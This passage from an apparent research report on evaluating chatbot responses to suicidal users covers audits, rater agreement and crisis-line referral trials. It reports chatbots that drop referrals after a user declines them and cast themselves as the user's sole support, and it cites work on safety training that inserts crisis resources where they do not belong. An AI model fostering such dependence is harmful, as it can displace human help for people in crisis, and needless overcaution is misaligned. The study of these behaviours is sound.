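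A surrogate such as suicidal ideation can also miss a real benefit. *Effectiveness of brief psychological interventions for suicidal presentations*, a review, describes a trial of a short therapy for people who had attempted suicide. The therapy reduced the risk of another attempt by 83% over two years but had no effect on ideation.

A chatbot could improve the average score and still increase suicide attempts if it helped some users and harmed others. Suppose 9,000 users have a passive wish to be dead and 1,000 intend to act. Engagement lowers the SIDAS score by two points in the larger group and raises it by three in the smaller one, so the average falls by 1.5 points. Attempts fall from 18 to 9 in the larger group but rise from 40 to 60 in the smaller one, so the total rises from 58 to 69. The average can improve while attempts increase because it gives every user equal weight, although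 most attempts come from a small minority.

Measuring ideation is therefore more useful for rejecting policies than for choosing one. If a policy makes ideation worse, the evaluator has good reason to stop, but if ideation improves, the policy's effect on attempts is still unknown.

### Losing track of people

The people at highest risk are the hardest to follow up. The 2007 crisis line study reached only 35.0% of 1,085 suicidal callers within three weeks. Its companion, *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007), reached 49.5% of 1,617 callers in crisis who were not suicidal. Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 (70%) of the 620 eligible callers they had selected, but counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies and found that many had excluded the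 callers at highest risk.

Recruiting more people makes up for those who don't answer the follow-up survey, but it doesn't remove the bias. Suppose each policy is tested on 1,000 people, and half of each group still have suicidal thoughts after a month. Under engagement, 80% answer the survey, and half of them report suicidal thoughts. Under the scripted refusal, 80% of the people who have recovered answer, but only 40% of those who are still suicidal do, perhaps because they felt rejected. The survey then has 400 answers from recovered people and 200 from suicidal ones, so the refusal appears to have cut the rate of suicidal thoughts from 50% to 33%.

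One safeguard is to calculate the lowest and highest totals possible given the missing answers. If 700 of 1,000 people reply and 14 report an attempt, the true number is between 14 and 314. The upper limit is far-fetched, but the wide range shows how much the result depends on assumptions about people who did not reply.

Official records can cover people who never answer a survey. Simon and colleagues identified non-fatal self-harm from health records and deaths from state mortality data, and included 98.7% of the people they randomised. *Protocol for a stepped-wedge, cluster randomized controlled trial* describes a plan, for an Australian trial of community suicide prevention, to count attempts from linked ambulance, emergency department and hospital admission data, and deaths from coroners' records.

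Linking a chatbot account to such records requires a verified identity and, in most cases, permission. Many people who confide in a chatbot do so because it feels anonymous, so those who agree may differ from other users. The researchers should ask for permission before assigning the policy, because the policy could otherwise affect who agrees. Records also miss attempts that never led to medical care. If engagement made people more willing to see a doctor after an attempt, more attempts would be recorded, and engagement could appear to cause attempts even if it didn't. A survey that asks everyone about untreated attempts would help reveal this.

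### Harms to count under every policy

The coping skills in the outpatient trial seemed harmless, but the people offered them had more self-harm. An evaluator should therefore look for harm under every policy, including the one that seems safest. The comparison would be biased if the evaluator looked for dependence only among users whose chatbot kept talking, or for unwanted police visits only among those referred to a crisis line.

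Hours of use are a poor measure of dependence because the policies differ in how long they keep people talking. A better measure is whether the person has confided in anyone else since the disclosure, and whether they now avoid doing so. To measure delayed care, the evaluator can record how many days pass before the person first speaks to a professional, and count those who never do.

Measuring police contact requires two questions: whether officers came, and whether the person wanted them to. Police contact may be more common when a policy involves friends or relatives. In *Third‐party callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (2022), crisis counsellors reported on 172 calls from people worried about someone at imminent risk of suicide. Emergency services became involved in 58.1% of these calls, somewhat more than in earlier research on calls from people at risk themselves. Some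 of these interventions may have saved lives, but someone who receives an unwanted police visit may not confide in anyone the next time. A feature such as OpenAI's Trusted Contact could lead to more calls of this kind.

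## Testing responses with simulated users first

In an audit, the evaluator plays the user, or has a language model do so, and grades the chatbot's replies. This can show within days how a chatbot responds when a user discloses suicidal thoughts, without exposing anyone in crisis to a bad reply or recruiting the tens of thousands of people needed for a trial that counts suicide attempts. It therefore makes sense to run an audit before any trial.

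### How an audit works

The evaluator first chooses how to produce the user's messages. With a fixed script, every chatbot receives the same messages, which makes the comparison fair but the conversation stilted. A language model playing an invented person can react to each reply, but then every chatbot has a different conversation. Part of the difference in scores may therefore come from the simulated user. Clinicians can also play the user, though this is slow. Chatbots may answer the same message differently, so the evaluator needs to run each conversation several times.

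The evaluator then grades the replies with a rubric, a list of questions such as whether the reply named a crisis line. A large audit produces tens of thousands of replies, so a language model usually grades them and people check a sample.

The results of that check are easy to misread. Suppose 95% of replies pass some item. Two raters who each passed 95% of replies at random would still agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

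κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, raters who agreed 94% of the time would have a kappa of only 0.37.

Nepal and colleagues had one person grade 100 replies without seeing the model's grades. The person and the model agreed on 90.9% of judgements, with kappas between 0.68 and 0.88 on the ten items the researchers analysed. The researchers left out items with a kappa of 0.60 or less, including whether a reply accepted the user's wish to talk only to the chatbot. That item would help measure dependence, but its kappa was only 0.28.

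### What chatbots do when the user declines help

*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) describes an older audit in which none of 29 commercial mental health chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. When Nepal and colleagues tested 17 chatbots from eight companies in September 2026, the first reply was no longer the main problem.

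Their script had 15 opening messages, five at each of the three levels of disclosure. They ran each opening ten times with each chatbot, for 150 conversations per chatbot and 2,550 in total. The simulated user declined each referral, for example with "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," until the chatbot replied without one or the user had declined ten times, and then changed the subject.

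The first reply contained a referral in 99.7% of conversations, and nearly all the referrals named a specific service. About 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety. Every scripted opening stated a wish to be dead or thoughts of suicide outright, so the referral rate may not hold for people who only hint at them. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users.

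The chatbots then differed in how long they kept making the referral. Eight of the 17 dropped it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, yet 27.4% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth. Flagship models were not reliably more or less persistent than cheaper ones. Chatbots persisted somewhat longer when the disclosure was more serious, through an average of 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 after a statement of intent. Severity made a larger difference once the subject had changed, when a referral reappeared in 40.0% of conversations about a passive wish and 68.4% of those about intent.

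Mean persistence fell most between versions in OpenAI's two model lines, where it dropped by about half. GPT-5.6 Luna still recommended outside help after the tenth refusal in 66.0% of conversations, but its successor, GPT-6 Luna, did so in only 20.7%. The other changes were small. Both Claude lines were already close to zero, and part of the decline in Gemini Flash came from blank replies, which the script counted as dropping the referral.

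The audit cannot show why persistence fell, or whether the fall is bad for users. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, a 2026 paper cited by Nepal and colleagues, argues that safety training can make chatbots less helpful by causing them to insert crisis resources where they do not belong. A developer who accepted that criticism might well reduce repeated referrals. Nepal and colleagues also cite a simulation study in which newer models asked about suicide more directly, though still inconsistently.

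Persistence is also a narrow measure because the count stops at the first reply without a referral. A chatbot that omits the referral once and gives it again two messages later scores the same as one that never gives it again. The researchers counted even passing mentions of a crisis line as referrals, and their two model judges sometimes disagreed about these mentions. The second judge found a referral in 11.4% of the replies that ended a count. Crediting those chatbots with one more refusal changed no average by more than 0.21, so the ranking is sound even though single conversations may be misclassified.

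### Repeating a referral and asking about safety

A chatbot can be persistent without being attentive. The table shows Nepal and colleagues' results for four chatbots. The first two columns give the share of replies after a refusal. The third gives the share of conversations in which a referral reappeared after the change of subject, and the last gives the share of replies after that change.

| Chatbot | Urged outside help | Asked about safety | Referral reappeared | Asked about safety after subject changed |
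|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.9% | 2.0% | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.5% | 97.0% | 89.3% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19.2% | 83.5% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.6% | 100.0% | 76.0% | 22.7% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash behaved much like a scripted refusal. It repeated the referral, almost never asked whether the user was safe, and offered to continue the conversation in only 0.7% of replies. But all 1,491 of its non-blank replies after a refusal were different, so it was not sending stored text. DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to the policy of giving one referral and then returning to ordinary service. GPT-5.6 Luna resembled engagement with referral, except that it asked about barriers in only 1.6% of its replies.

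Evaluators should not rank chatbots by persistence alone. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest persistence score of all 17 chatbots, but it asked about safety in every reply after a refusal and repeated the referral in three-quarters of conversations after the user changed the subject to medieval history.

The chatbots also differed in how often they told users to put distance between themselves and anything they could use for self-harm, which Whiteside considers especially effective. OpenAI's five models did so in 65% to 97% of replies after a refusal, while Grok 4.7 never did.

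No chatbot combined persistence, questions about safety, honesty about its limits and questions about what was stopping the user. The last was the rarest, although trials with people suggest that asking about barriers is worth testing.

Chatbots that gave up on the referral sooner more often presented themselves as the user's source of support. The correlation across the 17 chatbots was strong (−0.80). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the user's first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere" and asked about the user's safety, but no longer mentioned anyone else. The pattern supports the worry that a chatbot may take the place of human help, but the measurement is not very reliable. When four language models graded a shared sample of 200 replies, the main judge found that the chatbot presented itself as the source of support in 35.0% of them, while Claude Opus 5,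 as another judge, found this in 14.5% of those it managed to grade.

### Making engaged replies safer

The experiment by Goel and colleagues gives some idea of how a developer could reduce refusals without creating other faults. Each of the eight models answered the same social media posts under four conditions, with or without a label describing the post's signs of suicidal ideation or self-harm, and with or without a protocol that clinicians helped write. This design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the protocol. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the Reddit posts.

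| Condition | Failed to engage | At least one fault |
|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 12.9% | 55.5% |
| Label only | 1.2% | 71.8% |
| Protocol only | 1.4% | 2.6% |
| Label and protocol | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The protocol accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Adding both the label and the protocol reduced faults in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but the label alone sometimes replaced one fault with another. When Gemma-3-27B was told that a post from X described self-harm, its replies overlooked the person's distress less often, but the share with inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Some of these recommended irrelevant resources or escalated the situation inappropriately. Suppressing refusal inside two of the models did not reliably make their replies safer either.

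Under the protocol, a reply to a person in crisis should be "a brief safety bridge to real human help, not counselling". It should be under about 150 words, give emergency and crisis line numbers, and end by asking whether the person is safe and can contact someone. It must not offer coping exercises or help with solving problems. These instructions are close to what Whiteside recommends and cover only one reply, so the improvement is not evidence for long supportive conversations. Some of the improvement was also to be expected, because the protocol includes several things that earn credit under the rubric, such as pointing people to professional help.

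A model that engages at first may also withdraw later. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 clinicians and trainees played five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, a fully open model. Each message introduced one new risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, and the clinicians graded each of the 829 replies before continuing. The model nearly always expressed empathy, but only 14% of its replies invited the client to keep talking about the problem.

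These invitations to keep talking became rarer as risk factors accumulated. When a client mentioned past self-injury without suicidal intent, the estimated chance of an invitation was about 5% in the first reply and 0.8% in the seventh. Over the same conversations, the model became more likely to name the risk, so it seemed to recognise the danger better.

Each message lengthened the conversation and added a risk factor, so Judd and colleagues could not tell which of these made the model withdraw. Its behaviour also does not seem typical of current products. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 14 of the 17 chatbots offered to continue the conversation in at least 82.5% of replies after a refusal. The withdrawal is still a good reason to test long conversations in which the risk builds gradually, since a script that discloses everything in its first message would miss it.

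### The consumer app may behave differently

Most audits reach the model through a programming interface, which developers use to build it into their own software. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of interface or consumer website matters. In March 2026 they sent each of 30 questions about suicide to five chatbots, 100 times through the interface and 100 times through the website, and collected 30,000 single replies. A language model judged whether each reply answered the question directly, and it agreed with human raters on 96.3% of a sample (κ = 0.89).

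Most of the questions were requests for information. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the chatbots gave direct answers in 24.8% of replies through the developer interface and 4.6% through the websites. The websites' extra safeguards appear to prevent many harmful answers, and a small company's app built on the interface may lack them.

But the chatbots also answered requests for support less often on their websites (72.4% of replies) than through the interface (91.2%). Grok accounted for most of this gap. When the researchers wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok answered directly all 100 times through the interface and never on its website. An indirect answer could be a refusal with a link to a crisis service, so website users may have received something close to a scripted refusal while a developer testing the same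 chatbot saw it engage.

The difference was not always in the same direction. Gemini answered slightly more questions directly on its website than through the interface, and Claude answered the request for advice almost every time through both. Evaluators therefore cannot apply a standard correction to results from the interface, such as those of Nepal and colleagues, and have to audit each app to learn what its users experience. Companies can also update their apps without notice, so even this result may soon be out of date.

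### Three definitions of a good reply

Three recent tools use one language model to play the user and another to grade the conversation, but they reward different things. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the mental health company Spring Health, introduced VERA-MH in *VERA-MH Concept Paper*. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) publicly ranks 125 model configurations. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) present SIM-VAIL in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*.

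| Tool | Simulated user | What earns a good score |
|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH | Has a set level of suicide risk | Recognising the risk and guiding the user to human help |
| K-Bench | May reveal several risks over up to 20 turns | Recognising risk, asking about it, and staying supportive within proper limits |
| SIM-VAIL | Tries to draw out an unsafe reply within ten turns | Not reinforcing harmful beliefs, avoidance or dependence |

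In *VERA-MH*, Bentley, Gieringer and colleagues (2026) have the judge answer yes-or-no questions one at a time to make its answers more consistent and to show where a chatbot fails. K-Bench grades 47 components in seven areas and covers self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide. SIM-VAIL has 13 scales for mental health risk and gives its simulated users conditions such as depression, mania or psychosis, so suicide is only part of what it tests.

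The three judges would probably give different verdicts on the reply in which Claude Opus 5 promised that it was "not going anywhere." VERA-MH's judge might mark it down because the chatbot had stopped guiding the user to other people. K-Bench's would credit the question about safety, and SIM-VAIL's might flag the promise as encouraging the user to depend on the chatbot. Each verdict follows from a different idea of what a suicidal person needs, so none would be a mistake.

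K-Bench's scores vary most in risk exploration, which means asking about the danger and its context. Risk exploration scores ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 out of 100 and averaged 79.9, while clinical judgement scores averaged 99.8. Asking models to reason for longer did not help on average, and instructions to act therapeutically mainly helped the weaker models.

The tools can also produce different results on whether chatbots are improving. Weilnhammer and colleagues found less concerning behaviour in newer versions from every company but xAI, the maker of Grok, whereas Nepal and colleagues found less persistence in every newer version they tested. Both findings can be true, because a chatbot may become less likely to endorse a user's hopelessness and less likely to repeat a phone number. The two audits also covered different generations of models, since the newest model in SIM-VAIL's published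 results dates from 2025.

Clinicians do not fully agree on these grades. In SIM-VAIL, the correlation between two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange was 0.41, and the correlation between the model judge's ratings and a clinician's was 0.49. In K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same grade 89.4% of the time, but they agreed on the severity of the suicide risk only 65.7% of the time.

K-Bench's model judge matched the clinicians' consensus 94.2% of the time, which Vowels and colleagues present as greater consistency than the clinicians achieved with one another. This comparison favours the model because a consensus removes individual raters' errors, so a single clinician would also tend to agree with it more often than with a colleague. The percentages are also not corrected for chance agreement, which is high when nearly every reply passes.

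### What an audit cannot measure

An audit is better at finding dangerous behaviour than at ruling it out. If a chatbot makes no serious mistake in n independent conversations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate is about 3/n. After 150 conversations without a serious mistake, the true rate could still be 2%, or 20,000 people for every million who disclose suicidal thoughts. Running the same 15 openings ten times each also covers fewer situations than running 150 different openings.

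Before a trial, testing with simulated users is most useful for checking that each version of the chatbot follows its assigned policy. The evaluator can confirm that the scripted-refusal version never starts a conversation, that the engagement-with-referral version asks about barriers, and that no version gives out harmful information late in a long exchange.

Testing with simulated users shows much less about how people would react. In the script that Nepal and colleagues used, the user declined every referral in the same words, whatever the chatbot had said. This was necessary for a fair comparison, but it meant that even a perfectly chosen question about barriers could not have persuaded the user to call. A more flexible simulated user might agree to call, but that would only show what a language model predicts a person would do.

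Evidence that simulated users resemble suicidal people is also limited. Clinicians rated the realism of SIM-VAIL's users at 4.15 out of 5 on average, and *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes similar ratings for VERA-MH. These ratings are impressions of whether a conversation looks plausible. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users with 50 of real people's chatbot conversations. The studies that supplied those conversations had excluded anyone at risk, so the comparison could only show that simulated users resembled real ones when neither had suicidal thoughts.

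Because the users are simulated, the scores cannot show whether a response affects crisis line use or suicide attempts. A rubric instead scores responses against its authors' view of good care. They may have sound clinical reasons for this view, but the audit assumes it and does not test it. For example, a scripted refusal asks the user nothing, so it is bound to score low on K-Bench's measure of risk exploration, whether real people who received it would call a crisis line or close the app and tell nobody.

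## Measuring whether a referral leads to contact with a crisis line

Measuring whether users follow a referral requires trials with real people. In the main trials so far, everyone received a referral, and a randomly chosen group also had a short exchange about what might stop them from using it. None of the trials compared refusing to talk with having a long conversation. Their results therefore help evaluate whether a chatbot should ask about these barriers when it refers someone, but not whether it should keep talking.

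### The Koko trial

Koko is an app where people post about stressful situations and other users reply. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes a trial on the app, which Morris co-founded. In August and September 2017, Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions at signup. Its terms of service allowed research use of their posts. Software checked each post for signs that someone might be at risk of serious, imminent physical harm, and human moderators decided the uncertain cases. They flagged 1,580 people, 775 in the intervention group and 805 in the control group.

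Koko showed a list of crisis services to everyone it flagged. People in the control group then continued using the app as usual. Koko asked people in the intervention group how likely they were to try the services. Those who answered "very likely" also continued as usual, while the others saw a menu of common reasons for not using a crisis service. Tapping a reason opened a short message addressing it. For example, people who feared a visit from the police read that this happens in less than 1% of cases. Five hours later, Koko began asking both groups whether they had tried any of the services. The median person started the survey about 11 hours after seeing the list.

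Because people were assigned to a version at sign-up, 96% of them never entered the analysis. Excluding them did not bias the comparison, because the two versions were identical until Koko flagged someone. A chatbot company could also assign policies at sign-up, as long as the policies differ only after a disclosure.

Only about a third of the people flagged in the trial named suicidal thoughts as their main concern, and others named self-injury, eating disorders or abuse. Another third said Koko had misread their post or that it was about someone else. The researchers kept this group in the analysis because a person who fears the police might deny being in crisis.

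Of the people in the intervention group who answered the follow-up survey, only 21.8% had said they were very likely to use the services. Of these people, 69.0% later reported using one, compared with 43.3% of those who had seemed less willing. Overall, 48.9% of respondents in the intervention group and 39.8% in the control group reported using a service.

The 9.1-point difference understates the effect on the people who saw the menu, because it is averaged over everyone, including the "very likely" group, who never saw it. If being asked the question did not affect that group, the whole difference came from the other 78.2%, and the effect on them was about 9.1 / 0.782 ≈ 11.6 points. But Jaroszewski and colleagues note that the question may have led some people to use a service.

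"Used a service" also covers more than calling a crisis line. Only about 5% of respondents in each group named a suicide hotline. More named Crisis Text Line (18.5% in the intervention group and 14.4% in the control group), and many others did not say which service they had used.

### What the missing answers could hide

Only 652 of the 1,580 people (41.3%) answered the survey. If none of the others had used a service, uptake would be 20.5% in the intervention group and 16.1% in the control group, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. The paper gives a ratio of 1.20, but 20.5 divided by 16.1 is 1.27, so the difference is the better number to use.

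Counting the 928 non-responders as non-users is a guess, and not necessarily a cautious one, because the true effect could be smaller than 4.4 points or even negative. The only way to bound the effect without guessing is to fill in the missing answers in the most extreme ways possible.

| | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 775 | 805 |
| Reported using a service | 159 | 130 |
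| Reported not using one | 166 | 197 |
| Did not answer | 450 | 478 |
| Lowest possible uptake | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Highest possible uptake | 78.6% | 75.5% |

The effect is smallest if none of the intervention group's non-responders used a service and all of the control group's did:

159/775 − (130 + 478)/805 = 20.5% − 75.5% ≈ −55 points.

It is largest in the opposite case:

(159 + 450)/775 − 130/805 = 78.6% − 16.1% ≈ +62 points.

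These limits are about 117 percentage points apart, which is the sum of the two groups' shares of missing answers (58.1% and 59.4%). In a larger trial with the same response rate, the limits would be just as far apart. If respondents reported the same uptake, about 92% of each group would have to answer for the lower limit to rise above zero.

Both extremes are implausible, but a less extreme pattern could remove the effect. If 20% of the control group's non-responders and 13% of the intervention group's non-responders used a service, overall uptake would be 28% in both groups.

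Jaroszewski and colleagues found no significant sign that the type of crisis, level of risk or assigned group affected who answered, although people at high risk seemed slightly less likely to. They then used multiple imputation, which fills in each missing answer with a plausible value based on people with similar records, and does so many times to reflect the uncertainty. The result hardly changed across 1,000 filled-in datasets, or when they adjusted for differences recorded at the start.

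These checks narrow the range only if we assume that responders and non-responders with similar records were equally likely to have used a service. Nobody can test this assumption with the trial's data, which don't show whether non-responders used one. The records were also limited, since Koko did not collect age, gender or location.

The assumption could fail for ordinary reasons. Someone who ignored Koko's advice might ignore its survey too. If the barrier messages made people who had not called more reluctant to admit it, callers would be overrepresented among the intervention group's respondents. Some people may also have falsely reported using a service because the app had just encouraged them to use one. The trial is encouraging evidence that asking about barriers raises uptake, but it does not establish by how much.

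### The Dutch trial

113 Suicide Prevention, which runs the Dutch national helpline, has an online self-test based on the SIDAS questionnaire. About 70% of people who take it score at or above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, yet fewer than 10% of them go on to the page about contacting the helpline. *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) tested whether messages inspired by Koko's would help.

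The researchers randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not already very likely to contact the helpline. Each participant chose their main reason for not wanting to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read general advice, while the intervention group read a message written for the reason they had chosen, with quotes from counsellors and from someone who had sought help. At the end, everyone chose between a button marked "exit" and one marked "helpline".

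Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the intervention group and 35.7% of the control group chose the helpline. The 95% confidence interval for the tailored message's effect runs from a decrease of about 9 percentage points to an increase of about 4. Dropout was higher in the intervention group (39.5%) than in the control group (34.2%). If nobody who dropped out used the link, the shares would be 20.0% and 23.5%, so the tailored message still would not appear to help.

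The intervention group did report a greater intention to contact the helpline later, averaging 2.78 on a five-point scale compared with 2.55 in the control group. This may reflect a real change of mind, and the Koko trial gives some reason to take intentions seriously, since people who said they were very likely to use a service were more likely to report using it. But the Dutch participants had just read a message encouraging them to call and may have given the answer they thought was expected. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not find out who called.

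The two trials may disagree partly because they tested different things. Koko asked only the intervention group about its barriers, so its result combines the effects of the question and the answer. In the Dutch trial, both groups were asked, and only the answer varied. Both results make sense if thinking about the obstacle helps by itself. In the Koko trial, neither the number nor the type of messages people opened predicted whether they used a service, which slightly supports this explanation, though that analysis had few participants.

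A trial with three groups could test this explanation. The first would receive a referral alone, the second a referral and the question, and the third a referral, the question and a tailored answer. If the second and third groups contacted a crisis line at equal rates, a chatbot could ask what is stopping the user without needing a prepared answer for every reason.

The way a referral appears on the screen may matter more than its wording. In the Dutch trial, more than a third of the control group chose the helpline, compared with fewer than 10% of high scorers on the ordinary self-test, even though the trial excluded the people most eager to call. Some of this gap may be because the participants were volunteers, but the trial also presented the choice as two buttons that were hard to overlook.

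### Repeating the message to people who doubt crisis lines

The ResourceBot study suggests that Koko's result may not carry over to other settings. Coppersmith and colleagues, including Jaroszewski and Nock, followed 74 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for two weeks and asked about their intent several times a day. When someone reported intent above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the study's app sent them ResourceBot, which offered crisis services, asked about barriers and responded to the answer. The app sent it 221 times to 36 people. They opened it and submitted a response 87% of the time, but they often left partway, and fewer than half of the 221 exchanges reached the question about barriers. In follow-up surveys sent an hour later, nobody reported using a crisis service.

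The study had no control group and was small. If 35 people used the tool and none called, the true share of such people who would call could still be about 8%. These participants were also unusually sceptical. A third had called a crisis line before, and on average they rated its helpfulness at only 1.1 out of 5. A message that corrects misconceptions is unlikely to persuade people whose doubts come from experience.

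This table compares the uptake figures from the three studies. The third row counts only people who named Crisis Text Line or a suicide hotline.

| Study | What counted as uptake | Referral alone | With barrier messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaroszewski and colleagues | Reported using any listed service, respondents only | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| Same trial | As above, with non-responders as non-users | 16.1% | 20.5% |
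| Same trial | Named one of the two services, with non-responders as non-users | 7.7% | 9.9% |
| Van der Burgt and colleagues | Chose the helpline button, people who finished only | 35.7% | 33.1% |
| Coppersmith and colleagues | Reported using a crisis service in the follow-up survey | Not tested | 0% |

Uptake after a bare referral on Koko ranged from 8% to 40%, depending on how the evaluator defined it. A company could make its referrals look five times as effective by choosing the most favourable definition.

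### Why people do not call

On Koko, people asked about barriers could choose more than one reason. The most common was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police called (42.5%), feeling that their thoughts were too intense (30.7%), not trusting professionals (19.7%) and having no phone (13.7%).

In the Dutch trial, where people chose only one reason, 27% said their problems were not serious enough. About 21% thought the helpline could not help, 19% were scared to talk about their feelings and 12% would rather solve the problem themselves. The average participant scored about 33 on SIDAS, well above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, which means many people with severe suicidal thoughts did not regard them as serious.

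Koko's menu left out a similar reason, that people felt they were not in danger and could manage alone. This was one of the most common reasons in the 245 earlier explanations for avoiding crisis services that its researchers analysed. The researchers did not write a message about it because they could not know whether the person was wrong, and a correction might feel dismissive. They could use two or three fixed sentences to explain how often crisis lines call the police, but not to assess whether someone is in danger. A chatbot that keeps talking could ask more about the person's situation, though no trial here tested whether that leads to more calls.

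Among ResourceBot's participants, 49 of 74 said at the start that crisis lines would not help. When they had a choice, participants asked for text services about four times as often as phone services. If a chatbot offers only a phone number, people who would have texted a service may therefore not contact one.

Some groups have additional reasons not to contact a crisis line. Bornheimer, Lapidos and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing an Intervention to Increase Engagement with the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline Resource*, interviewed ten patients and staff at an American community mental health service about people with schizophrenia and related disorders. The interviewees described fears of the police and hospital that came from earlier experiences of restraint. One staff member said that signs for 988 are everywhere but don't explain what happens when someone calls.

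The popularity of "I just want to chat" matters most for the choice between refusing and engaging. A chatbot that keeps talking gives these people the chat they wanted, so they may be less likely to call a crisis line. But it also has more chances to learn why they are reluctant and to describe what a call is like, which may make them more likely to call. Koko's trial cannot show which effect is larger, because both groups could keep using the app.

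### Clicks are not calls

Clicks are the easiest form of uptake to record, but they can greatly overstate contact. Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues (2023), in *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, ran an advertisement for the American crisis line for 16 days in 2019. Google showed it 16,505 times to people who searched for terms related to suicide. They clicked on it 664 times (4.0% of showings) and made 101 calls (15.2% of clicks and 0.6% of showings).

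This part of the research was not randomised, so it cannot show how many callers would have found the number anyway. Google often displays its own crisis line banner above such results. Without the advertisement, someone who clicked on it might have used the banner or ignored it.

In the second part, in Australia in 2022, Google randomly sent people who clicked the advertisement to either a general page or one designed for their age group. This randomisation did not compare the advertisement with no advertisement. The advertisement received 6,227 clicks, of which the researchers counted 1,419 (22.8%) as leading to engagement. Engagement included clicking a link to call a service, but also downloading a file or staying on the site for more than two minutes, so the figure does not show how many people contacted a service.

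As in the Dutch trial, tailoring did not help. Among people who searched for general signs of distress, such as loneliness or debt, engagement was lower on the age-specific pages (20.3%) than on the general page (23.9%). People who searched for explicit statements of suicidal intent were less likely to click on the advertisement (3.5%) than people who searched for help (6.3%). An average click rate can therefore hide a lower rate among the people the referral is most meant for.

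Participants in the ResourceBot study could open a list of crisis services at any time. They selected a service from it 199 times, but in their daily surveys they reported only one call to a crisis line. Some may just have been exploring the app.

More recent figures from social media are a poor guide to what people would do after disclosing suicidal thoughts. *Using Instagram to Promote Youth Mental Health* reports 4,148 link clicks from 287,100 viewers, or about 1.4%, for a set of videos aimed at young Americans. However, the study tested a way to reduce the stigma of depression, and its viewers were not necessarily in crisis.

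Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, studied a setting closer to a chatbot's. Many social media platforms automatically show a hotline number when someone searches for or posts a word such as "suicide", but the researchers noted that little research had examined whether young people then use it. They ran a randomised test of a single-session intervention embedded in social media, a short programme that people complete in one sitting. Morris was again an author, so the Dutch trial is especially valuable as a test by a different group.

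### Measuring uptake from a chatbot

There appear to be no published figures on how many chatbot users contact a crisis line after a referral. Companies could easily collect some of this data. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines that users can reach through one-click messages, so the company could compare how often users click under different response policies.

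An evaluator should check that hotline links work before counting clicks on them. *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework*, a 2026 audit, found that some hotline links in the app Youper did nothing when tapped and that one led to a Wikipedia list of crisis lines. The app Wysa let users dial a hotline with one tap. An evaluator comparing the two apps could mistake a broken link for a user's reluctance to seek help.

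To measure contacts, a company could give each policy its own phone number and text keyword, both of which forward to the crisis line's normal queue. The crisis line could then report how many contacts came from each group without identifying anyone. This would avoid most of the missing answers that weaken the Koko trial. It would still miss people who dial a number they already know, and would count repeat callers more than once unless the crisis line could recognise them.

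Olson, Madeira and Zuromski (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Analysis of Discussions about Chatbots In Crisis Conversations*, examined comments about chatbots in more than 12,000 conversations at Crisis Text Line in 2025. Such records can show how people describe a chatbot's advice, but not what share of people who receive a referral go on to make contact, because they leave out everyone who never did.

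The closest figure for referrals that follow a supportive conversation comes from krisenchat, a German service where young people exchange messages with human counsellors. In *The Impact of a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service on Further Help-Seeking*, 120 of 247 users (48.6%) said they had contacted the service or person their counsellor recommended, so people can have a supportive conversation and also seek outside help. But the recommendations were often to see a therapist or talk to a parent, rather than to contact a crisis line. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the conversation made contact more likely.

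Even a real increase in uptake may have only a small effect on suicide attempts. With the illustrative values from the earlier model, raising uptake from 16.1% to 20.5% would prevent about 1.3 attempts per 10,000 people. That benefit may well justify adding a few automated sentences, but its size depends on what happens once someone calls.

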